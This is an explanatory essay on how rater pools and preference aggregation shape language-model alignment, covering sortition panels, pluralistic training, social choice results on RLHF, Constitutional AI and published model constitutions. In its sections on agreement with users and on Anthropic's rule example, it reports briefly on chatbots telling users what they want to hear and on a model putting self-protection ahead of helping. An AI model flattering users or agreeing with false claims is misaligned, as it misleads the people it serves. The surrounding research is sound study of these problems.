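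They used LEXIMIN, an algorithm that designs a lottery over all the panels that meet the quotas. It makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Participants had about a 10% chance of selection on average, but people from groups that were scarce in PRISM had a higher chance. Two people with the same recorded traits always had the same chance.

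The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on four versions of the data using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For one version, they weighted all the raters by their chance of selection instead of drawing a panel.

They evaluated the models using the 75 principles that American participants had produced for *Collective Constitutional AI*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle, 3,000 in all, and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The last column below shows how many of the other four models each model beat on average.

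| Training data | Raters | Pairs of answers | Passes through the data | Models beaten, out of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | 1.49 |
| All raters | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | about 2 | 2.01 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Panel chosen by lot | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |

In direct comparisons, the panel's model beat the model trained on all raters 61.8% of the time and the one trained on the US sample 57.6% of the time. The order was the same with two smaller Llama models. Sana and colleagues conclude that a demographically representative pool brings a model closer to values that a representative public has chosen.

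But the panel's model differed in more than its raters. Every model received the same number of updates, so those with less data went through it more often, and the models trained on the smallest datasets did best. With the smallest Llama model, training on data from all raters barely improved on no training (1.84 against 1.78), while training on the panel's data reached 2.33. It would be strange for the choice of raters alone to make a difference several times larger than the gain from training on all of them.

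The researchers partly checked this by retraining the 8B models for the panel and the US sample with fewer updates, so that their parameters moved about as far as those of the model trained on all raters. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. Even with fewer updates, training went through the panel's data about 12 times.

Choosing the panel also changed which conversations were in the data, because PRISM's participants wrote their own requests. Each panel member counted equally, whereas in the data from all raters, people who supplied more pairs had more influence. A panel of 145 people drawn at random from PRISM, with the same training and weighting, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the quotas.

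Chance is another problem, because the researchers drew only one panel. Their margins of error come from resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, so they don't measure how much the result would change with another 145 people. Only 56 members of this panel were in PRISM's US study, yet the model trained on this panel beat the one trained on PRISM's US sample at following American principles. This might be because the quotas covered traits such as religion that PRISM hadn't used to match its US sample, or it might be due to chance in who was selected.

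The comparison between weighted and unweighted raters is cleaner, since both models were trained on the same people and conversations, with the same number of updates. The weighted model won 52.0% of the time, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. This small advantage could come from the demographic weights or from preventing prolific raters from having more influence.

It is also unclear what a higher ranking means. Many of the principles describe good behaviour in general, such as being impartial, so a model could rank higher just by giving clearer answers. The ranking also reflects GPT-5.2's interpretation of the principles, and nobody asked Americans which answers they preferred.

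### Training on one group at a time

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five chatbot answers to requests about gender and scored them on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers had varied the answers by telling the chatbot to respond as, for example, a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

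Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did (18%). Conservative participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal participants did (about 27%), and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did (44%). The percentages, as given in the paper, are probably differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in the ratings themselves, because its statistical model estimates those odds.

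The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They repeated this with seven starting models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. They report the differences as follows:

| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women's ratings, compared with men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
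| Liberals' ratings, compared with conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White participants' ratings, compared with Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

These three gaps, of three to five percentage points, are statistically significant but small compared with the effects of some technical choices. Training on the majority's rating of each answer instead of on every rating changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings.

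Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. One possible reason is that if a group already finds most answers emotionally aware, its ratings change the model less. Another is that these models learned a different idea of emotional awareness, which GPT-4o-mini's scores didn't capture. Those scores matched human experts' scores 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whether Black participants would agree with them. To find out, Ali and colleagues would have needed members of each group to judge the trained models.

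The groups also rated partly different answers. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, from a pool of 1,761 answers. If the White participants supplied as many ratings and the answers were chosen at random, only about a third of the answers rated by one group would also be rated by the other. Using seven starting models doesn't remove this problem, because all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings. The researchers could have checked how much this matters by training models on two random halves of one group and measuring how much the models differed.

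Even so, this study is better evidence than the sortition study that a model's behaviour can depend on who rated the answers. The requests came from one fixed set, every group contributed the same amount of data, and the largest threat to the result is chance differences in who saw which answer. The study covers only one sensitive subject, and the researchers made the answers unusually provocative, so the effect in an ordinary dataset may well be smaller.

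### Other influences on a model's values

In commercial models, other influences could be mistaken for the raters' effect or hide it. The earliest is the text the model first learned from. The base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested already matched some groups better than others before any rater had judged an answer. Ziems and colleagues point out that developers' values can also enter at this stage, through the filters that decide which text is good enough to train on. Human feedback then starts from whatever the model has learned, and the penalty for moving too far from that starting point limits how much raters can change it.

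The requests matter as well, because raters can only disagree about the topics they are given. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 items from Anthropic's preference data by the main value each expressed. About 37% concerned seeking information for a particular purpose, and another 31% concerned knowledge for its own sake. Only 6% concerned well-being and peace, and 3% justice and human or animal rights. If two groups of raters disagree about justice but agree on how to explain a recipe, a model trained on such data will probably be much the same whichever group rates it.

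These figures describe what the data contains, not what the raters preferred. Obi and colleagues combined preferred and rejected answers, so a value that appeared equally often in both would count towards their totals but would not train the model to favour it. Their labels also depended on their own list of values, although the five researchers who did the labelling, from India, the US, Nigeria and Pakistan, agreed closely.

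Written guidelines can lead two different pools of raters to give similar ratings. For example, OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first, and another group given the same instruction might have rated answers similarly. A study of raters without guidelines may therefore overstate how much the pool matters when a developer gives detailed instructions.

### When the answers are too alike

Raters also need answers that differ in ways they care about. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. If every answer is secular, raters who would want comfort that draws on their faith can't express that preference.

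*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a large test of this problem by researchers at Meta. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Participants saw everyday requests in their own languages and chose among four answers to each. Two took opposite sides on some value, one was balanced, and one was the usual answer from Llama 3.3.

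The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. In every country, people's average choices centred on the balanced answers, but many people leaned clearly in each direction on both scales.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the two scales. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the side of reason and autonomy. Only 41% of participants had preferences within the models' range. The other 59% didn't necessarily dislike the models' answers, because the main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose the usual Llama answer. Someone who leans towards tradition may also be happy with a secular packing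 list.

Asking one model for several answers didn't help much. Developers usually get different answers by adding randomness to the choice of each word, but this changes the wording more than the values. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that favoured tradition, and 30% included one that favoured security. When the researchers asked the model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values, the shares rose to 60% and 53%, even though the instruction didn't mention tradition or security.

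The same study also tested whether a model could learn a preference from each kind of data. It used requests from PRISM and had GPT-4o act as a rater who always favoured one value, such as tradition, then trained two Llama models on GPT-4o's choices. When GPT-4o chose among PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the trained models expressed the value hardly more often than before. When it chose among deliberately varied answers from a single model, the models adjusted by further training won about 70 to 90% of comparisons with the original models.

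Because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, the test doesn't show how well a model would learn real people's preferences. But an unnaturally consistent rater should have made learning easier, so the failure with the original answers suggests that the answers themselves were the problem. The failure also makes the sortition study harder to explain, because if PRISM's answers hardly differ on religion and tradition, matching a panel to the American public on religion can't have taught the model much about religious values. Ali and colleagues, by contrast, gave their raters answers that were very different from one another.

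If a developer asks for drafts with different values, some will contain opinions that no user wanted in an email or a travel plan, and raters may reject those drafts because the opinions are out of place, not because they disagree with the values. When the Meta researchers collected their own dataset, Community Alignment, they kept one ordinary answer in the first set of each conversation. The dataset has comparisons from 3,603 raters, and about two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so researchers can compare different people's choices between the same texts.

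### Three datasets and agreement with the user

A comparison of how often people prefer agreeable answers shows that Community Alignment differs from older datasets in more than its raters. Chatbots often tell users what they seem to want to hear, and one explanation is that raters prefer such answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this explanation on conversations in which the user had made a claim. They used an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

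| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | False claims about morals or relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's preference data | Hired raters acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Hired raters in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Agreeing with the user is often the right choice when the user has made a correct factual claim, and in all three datasets people were more likely to prefer agreement in that case. The last column, which covers claims that the grader judged invalid, is more worrying because Arena's visitors strongly favoured answers that agreed with the user.

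This comparison can't show whether the international raters were less susceptible to flattery, because the three datasets differ in more than who rated the answers. They contain different requests, and Arena usually shows answers from two different models, while Community Alignment deliberately varies the values in its answers. Arena's visitors choose what they like, while Anthropic's raters chose the more helpful answer as if they had made the request themselves. In 70% of Community Alignment's comparisons, the two answers tied on agreement, so raters had fewer chances to reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, several of whom helped to build Community Alignment, say that preferences depend on whom researchers ask, what they show them and how they put the question.

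### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies keeps the base model and the requests the same and changes only who is in the rater pool. Researchers could do this with 2,000 requests, showing every rater the same deliberately varied answers to a given request. Some pools would resemble a typical contractor's staff, such as graduates under 45 who already rate answers online, and others would match the adult population. Each pool would have 200 people judging 50 requests each under the same instructions, so that five people in every pool judged each request.

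The researchers would recruit four separate pools of each kind and train a model on each pool's comparisons. Without these repeats, they couldn't tell whether a difference between models came from the make-up of the pools or from which 200 people happened to be in each one. The eight pools would make 80,000 comparisons, costing $40,000 at 50 cents each. Every model would start from the same point and receive the same number of updates.

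People from many backgrounds who were not in the pools would then compare each model's answers to new requests with the base model's, without knowing which was which. If the share of comparisons won typically varied by two percentage points among models from the same kind of pool, the researchers could use four pools of each kind to measure the average difference between the two kinds to within about 3.5 points. They could also see whether older or more religious people, for example, preferred models from the representative pools even if the public as a whole had no preference.

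Repeating the work with ordinary, similar answers would show how much of the effect depends on giving raters answers that really differ. Repeating it with detailed guidelines for raters would show how much of the effect a developer's instructions remove.

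## Can one reward model serve groups that disagree?

Ordinary RLHF combines raters' choices into a single reward for each answer, even when the raters disagree. An answer that serves the public worse on average can get a higher reward than a better one, even if the pool of raters matches the public exactly.

### A representative pool with an unrepresentative reward

Suppose 65% of a chatbot's users belong to group X and 35% to group Y, and the developer hires raters in the same proportions. When they compare answers A and B, group X's raters choose A 80% of the time and group Y's only 2% of the time. The share of the whole pool's choices that go to A is:

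0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 2% = 52.7%

A therefore gets the higher reward, by the natural logarithm of 52.7/47.3, or about 0.11.

Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each group separately gives a different result. Group X's choices imply that A is better by 1.39, and group Y's imply that B is better by 3.89. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.65 × 1.39 − 0.35 × 3.89, or about −0.46, which favours B.

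The two results differ because a percentage can't fall below zero. If group Y chose A 0.2% of the time instead of 2%, its preference for B would grow from 3.89 to 6.21, but A's share of the pool's choices would only fall to 52.1%. The mix of groups matters too:

| Group X's share | Choices going to A | A's reward minus B's | Average utility of A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 41.0% | −0.36 | −1.25 |
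| 65% | 52.7% | +0.11 | −0.46 |
| 80% | 64.4% | +0.59 | +0.33 |

A gets the higher reward once group X's share exceeds about 62%, but it has the higher average utility only when that share exceeds 74%. If the developer hired equal numbers from each group, B would get the higher reward. B also has the higher average utility for the real public, but the two results agree only because the equal pool over-represents group Y. Sana and colleagues, whose panel matched American adults on seven traits, say they did not try to solve the general problem of combining preferences.

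The average is meaningful only if utilities can be compared between people, so that one unit is worth as much to someone in group X as to someone in group Y. Choices can't establish this, because group Y may care more about the answer, or its raters may just be more careful. The formula also treats a group that wavers the same as one that is firmly split, so group X's 80% may hide strong preferences on both sides.

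Small errors can also reverse the average. If the developer asks 50 people from group Y, 2% is one person. If four of them had chosen A, the average would slightly favour A.

### Training as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when raters differ in ways it can't see. They call these differences "hidden context", which includes a rater's identity, income or instructions. They proved that training on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, after a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. If there are m answers, and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins, then:

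BC(a) = (1/m) × the sum of p(a, b) over all answers b

Answer a gets a higher reward than answer b exactly when it has a higher Borda count, which is its average win rate against the other answers. This happens because training adjusts each answer's reward until its predicted average win rate matches the real one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so the rewards end up in the same order as the real averages.

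The proof assumes unlimited data and an equal chance of comparing any two answers. As *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out, it also assumes a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models only approximate this because they have to score answers they have never seen.

With two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, so A wins in the example. With more answers, an answer can lose even though a majority prefers it to each rival. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) imagine five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. If everyone compares every pair, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two. Red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people put blue first.

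Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this result counterintuitive, but red is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Green's effect on the result is harder to defend. Without green, blue would have beaten red by three to two, so a developer can change which answer comes out best by adding one that nobody ranks first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule can also reward lying. If the three people who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, blue would win with six comparisons to green's five and red's four. A hired rater who judges thousands of unrelated answers has little reason to do this, but people organising a campaign on a public voting site might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers "random dictatorship", a rule that picks one person at random and follows that person's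 preferences. This removes the incentive to lie, but each decision ignores everybody else's preferences.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities if a single rater judges each pair of answers, which is how OpenAI collected most of its InstructGPT comparisons. The paper also cites a result that, as a pool grows, it becomes almost certain that majorities will form a cycle, with more people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce a cycle, because A's reward would have to be higher than itself. That result is about preferences in general, though, and people who differ only along one scale, such as how formal they like a note to be, needn't produce cycles.

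Following the majority may still be the wrong aim. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but badly harms the students who need the money.

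Training ranks answers by average utility if raters differ only by noise of the same kind for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't always reveal which answer has the highest average utility, no matter how many a developer collects. They also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A few people who badly want a chatbot to spread a conspiracy theory could outweigh many who would mildly prefer that it didn't.

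### How far average welfare can fall

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average utility a training method can lose. They define its distortion as the largest value, over all possible populations, of:

best attainable average utility / average utility the method achieves

A distortion of one is perfect, and a distortion of two means that users might get only half the benefit they could have had. Each person gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, where β is how reliably choices follow utilities. If people would pick an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

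When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At a β of 4.6, this is about 2.34. To see where the loss comes from, suppose 19% of people give one answer a utility of 1 and many other answers 0, while the remaining 81% give that answer 0 and the others 0.1. The first answer has an average utility of 0.19, more than twice the others' 0.08. But the 19% can at most choose it every time, however strongly they prefer it, and all raters together pick it over each rival almost exactly half the time. No method can tell from these choices that it is the best answer.

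A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. It uses no reward model and searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. If majorities form a cycle among three answers, for example, it might give each answer a third of the time.

Ordinary RLHF has a weaker guarantee. If nothing limits how far training can move the chatbot, distortion is at most the square of the earlier figure, or about 5.5. Normal practice does limit how far the chatbot can move from its starting point, and Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, most comparisons involve a popular answer that the chatbot can hardly ever give. An answer that a tiny minority loves beats this popular one slightly more often than an answer that the majority quite likes does, so it gets a higher reward, although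 it serves people much worse on average.

That example depends on raters mostly comparing answers that the chatbot rarely gives. Developers usually have raters judge answers from the model in training or a similar one, and Gölz and colleagues don't settle how large the distortion can be in that case. Their results also describe worst cases, so they don't show that any existing chatbot loses half of its possible benefit. Nash learning has a better guarantee, but that doesn't help in the two-group example. Nash learning would always give answer A, because 52.7% of choices are for A.

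### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

Average welfare can be high while one group does badly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, calculated how badly a single reward model must fit a particular group. The distance between its parameters and those that would suit the group is at least:

ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D caps the size of the numbers the model uses to describe an answer. The fit gets worse as a group becomes smaller or more unusual. In the two-group example, the pooled figure of 52.7% is 27 percentage points from group X's figure but 51 from group Y's.

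Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, which sounds more dramatic than it is. One number can't equal two different numbers, and the formula gives a minimum for the mismatch. They also measured the effect, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
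| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so with a majority of just two to one, the model was already useless for the minority.

Their remedy starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own raters' choices, and repeats the assignment and retraining. It then trains the chatbot to improve the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. With 60 simulated raters from two equal groups, the method put everyone in the correct group after four rounds.

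When GPT-4 judged answers by the minority's tastes, it chose the resulting chatbot's over the original model's 56 to 60% of the time, compared with 45 to 46% for chatbots trained with a single reward model on ten-to-one data. But that chatbot appears to have had the advantage of evenly split data. Its gains over chatbots trained with a single reward model on an even split ranged from under one percentage point to eight, and the researchers used only 50 test requests.

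In a smaller test, a majority wanted film reviews to be positive and a minority wanted them to be short. The remedy satisfied both groups, because a review can be short and positive. Groups X and Y would be harder to satisfy, because they want opposite things.

In the two-group example, the developer also can't tell from the ratings which group is worse off, because that requires comparing levels of reward and the Bradley–Terry formula only determines differences. Suppose the chatbot can give A some of the time and B the rest, and the developer wants to make the worse-off group as well off as possible. How often it should give A depends on what counts as zero reward for each group, which the raters' choices don't determine. The chatbot should give A 74% of the time if each group's less preferred answer counts as zero, 26% if the preferred answer does, and 50% if the midpoint does.

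A rule that helps the worst-off group also does not weight groups by size. This protects minorities, but it lets a group with 1% of the people determine what everyone else sees as long as its reward is the lowest.

### Keeping track of disagreement

A developer could train a reward model to report how much people disagree about an answer instead of averaging the disagreement away. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of scores. One version learns an average score μ and a standard deviation σ. The chance that a rater prefers a to b is then:

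Φ((μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability.

They tested the method on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which standard each rater had used. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness data and 77% when it learned from the harmlessness data, but only 53% when it learned from both. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that raters were applying different standards.

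The researchers also tried requests designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data gave the harmful answer the higher score 25.1% of the time. The best distributional model did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range of scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

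But when the researchers used the models' average scores, the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one, at 30.5% and 32.1%. The improvement came from choosing to be cautious, and the developer has to make that choice. Caution suits dangerous requests, but on politics or religion it could penalise any answer that some people strongly dislike, leaving only bland ones. The range also doesn't show who disagrees, so the low score could come from experts who have noticed an error or from people who object to the subject.

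*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that keeps track of who disagrees. A developer decides how many seats on a jury go to raters with particular characteristics, and a model learns how each rater in the dataset judges. The system then repeatedly draws raters to fill the seats, predicts their verdicts on a new case and takes the median result across juries, so that a few odd juries have little effect.

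A jury of 12 would give answer A about 54% of the vote on average with eight seats for group X and four for group Y, but 41% with six seats each. The developer can see and defend this choice of seats, which is better than hiding it in the make-up of the pool. But these juries don't discuss anything, and the people whose votes are predicted may never see the case, so they resemble a weighted survey more than a real jury. The predictions may also be poor for people who have rated only a few answers.

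### Giving groups different answers

If group X likes A and group Y likes B, the simplest solution is to give each group what it likes. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a way to do this when people belong to several groups at once. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations of membership, and training a separate model for each would leave very little data for most of them.

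Their algorithm keeps one mix of answers for each group and blends the mixes of all the groups a person belongs to. It learns from one comparison per person. Brodkey and colleagues proved that, with enough data, it gives every listed group the best guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the population as a whole. The guarantee for each group is relative to the best single mix for that group.

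They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The algorithm saw only simulated choices based on the ratings, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure how well the results suited six groups, defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different kinds of people. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group:

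| Method | Coffee | Simulated ratings of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixes that depend on a person's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| One mix for everyone, from Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the group's best mix would have given it 28% more benefit than the mix it got. The new algorithm did clearly better than Nash learning, but in the coffee test, so did simply serving all four coffees equally often, with no learning. Learning one mix for everyone had raised average welfare at the expense of some groups. With the chatbot answers, serving all the options equally often did much worse, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

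Brodkey and colleagues describe both tests as exploratory. They chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, and people may disagree about coffee in simpler ways than about politics. The theory also shows that small groups are hard to serve. The error for a group depends mainly on how many raters come from it, and halving that error takes about four times as many raters. Adding another group adds little difficulty unless that group is small.

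Giving different groups different answers helps only if group membership predicts what people like. Brodkey and colleagues proved that their guarantee can approach perfection when a group's members share a favourite answer, but that it can't improve on the guarantee of Nash learning when membership reveals nothing about preferences. Age, gender and race often reveal little about individual judgements, so grouping people by them may bring only small gains.

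Training a separate model on each person's choices avoids the need for groups, but one person supplies little data, and in PRISM-X personal models did barely better than a shared one. Personal models also can't settle disagreements about harm to others. For example, the imaginary manager who wanted to avoid hiring women might be happy with a chatbot trained on his preferences, even if it helped him discriminate.

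### Choosing the groups and weights

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Social choice theorists have spent decades working out which voting rules respect majorities, resist lying or protect minorities, and which of these properties can't be combined. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) goes further, arguing that every method of learning from preferences is already a voting rule, whether or not its designers intended it to be one.

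The comparison with voting has limits. An election has a short list of candidates, while a chatbot could give countless answers. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) examines how such differences affect well-known results about voting. The model also changes while developers collect the data, so the options change too. Social choice theory is most useful for showing how a given rule affects people who disagree. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, the newer methods make the rule more explicit, but some of the work linking them to social choice is in preprints and is not yet settled practice.

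Developers also can't use the theory to decide which people form a group. Suppose X and Y are religious and secular users, but the developer groups people by age, and every age group is 65% religious. Each age group then chooses answer A 52.7% of the time. Separate models for each age group, a jury with seats for each age group and a rule that helps the worst-off age group would all choose A, and none would reveal the disagreement between religious and secular users. Chakraborty and colleagues sort raters by their choices, so they don't have to name the groups, but they do have to set the number of groups in advance. If they allow for two and there are three, the method puts people who disagree into the same group.

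Weights raise similar questions. Counting every user equally favours group X, while giving the groups equal weight favours group Y. Coyne thinks the choice depends partly on the raters' role. If raters are applying the developer's standards, there is probably no reason to adjust for the size of a minority, but there may be if they are providing evidence of a community's views or deciding on its behalf. He also notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others. Group Y might have that chance if it usually agreed with group X and lost on only a few questions. If it lost on every question about religion, it would find weighting each person equally harder to accept.

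## Do written rules, expert rubrics and AI graders remove the problem?

A developer could avoid some of these choices about groups and weights by relying on fewer ordinary raters. It could write rules for how a chatbot should behave and have an AI model apply them. It could also pay experts to list what a good answer contains, or have a model predict how people would answer. These methods remove the developer's dependence on a narrow group only if the rules, the criteria and the model's judgement come from a broader range of people.

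### Constitutional AI

Anthropic relied on people to pick out harmful answers for its first preference data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave that job to a model. They took a chatbot trained only to be helpful and sent it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommended an app. The researchers then told the chatbot to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer and to rewrite the answer. The new answer called the idea an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The chatbot critiqued and revised its answer to each request four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers trained a new model on the revised answers.

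The next stage produced preference data. The new model wrote two answers to each request, and a second model chose between them using one of 16 principles. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers trained a reward model on the probabilities that the second model gave to each answer.

A probability of 0.7 for answer A affects a reward model in the same way as 70% of raters choosing A, and implies a reward difference of about 0.85. But it measures one model's confidence under one principle, not how many people agree. When the model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and chatbots trained on its choices gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore restricted the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the implied reward difference to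 about 0.41, however bad the worse answer is. They picked this range because it gave better results, so the strength of these preferences doesn't reflect how strongly any person felt.

People still supplied much of the data. The final reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Raters' views of helpfulness had also shaped the chatbot that wrote the critiques. People wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests, and hired raters made more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate the finished chatbots.

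Those raters preferred the chatbots trained on AI feedback to chatbots trained on human judgements of harm, but the comparison was not quite fair. When Anthropic collected the human judgements, it asked only about harm, and raters often rewarded evasive replies. For the evaluation, it told raters to prefer answers that explained why the chatbot objected over equally harmless but evasive ones. The evaluation therefore used a different standard from the one the chatbots trained on human judgements had learned, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Collecting new human judgements under the new instructions would have made a better comparison. The result is good evidence that a developer can change its standard quickly by rewriting a principle, but weaker evidence that a model judges harm better than people do.

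Bai and colleagues also argue that written principles are more transparent than tens of thousands of choices. But reading the principles may reveal less than one would hope. Using more principles in the critique stage did not noticeably change how harmless the revised answers were. The largest models did about as well when they revised their answers without a critique, and their critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. The chatbot had probably already learned a broad concept of harm, which the principles prompted it to apply.

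Many of the 16 principles were similar, so a different list might still have an effect. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, the public's preference for the "least scary" answer seems to have led a chatbot to refuse to write a horror story.

Coyne distinguishes the judgement in the principles from the judgement in applying them. Developers who choose fairly specific principles are extending their own views. The model that applies a principle draws on the text it first learned from for evidence about what words such as "polite" mean. That text comes from far more people than any rater pool, but nobody selected them to represent the public, and people who write a lot online count for more than people who don't.

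### Who writes the rules now

Bai and colleagues described their choice of principles as ad hoc and thought a larger group of stakeholders should refine them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since consulted the public, but their staff still write and approve the documents that describe how their models should behave.

Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the previous one, from 2023, was a list of principles taken from outside sources, including a United Nations declaration. The new one is mostly original prose. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Amanda Askell wrote most of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky also made significant contributions. Several Claude models contributed too, so earlier models helped to write the standard for later ones. Outside experts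 in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy also helped, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions. A model that learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help might come to put protecting itself ahead of helping the person. Anthropic therefore tries to explain its reasons, and keeps firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would be severe. Explaining the reasons answers part of the criticism of expert systems, whose rules often left out the reasons an expert would use to recognise an exception.

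Anthropic accepts that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. The more a document leaves to judgement, the more a model's behaviour depends on how the developer trains it. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* argues that much of the constitution is deliberately vague and that Anthropic should describe the training in more detail. Some of the outline is public. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the constitution's use in supervised and reinforcement learning. Techzine's *Anthropic publishes new constitution for AI model Claude* adds that models use the constitution to generate training data, for example by simulating conversations in which its guidelines apply.

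OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes to the document, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from a range of departments approve the final version. The company was pleasantly surprised by how often staff reached consensus once they had written down the trade-offs precisely. But people who chose to work at the same company may agree more easily than the public would.

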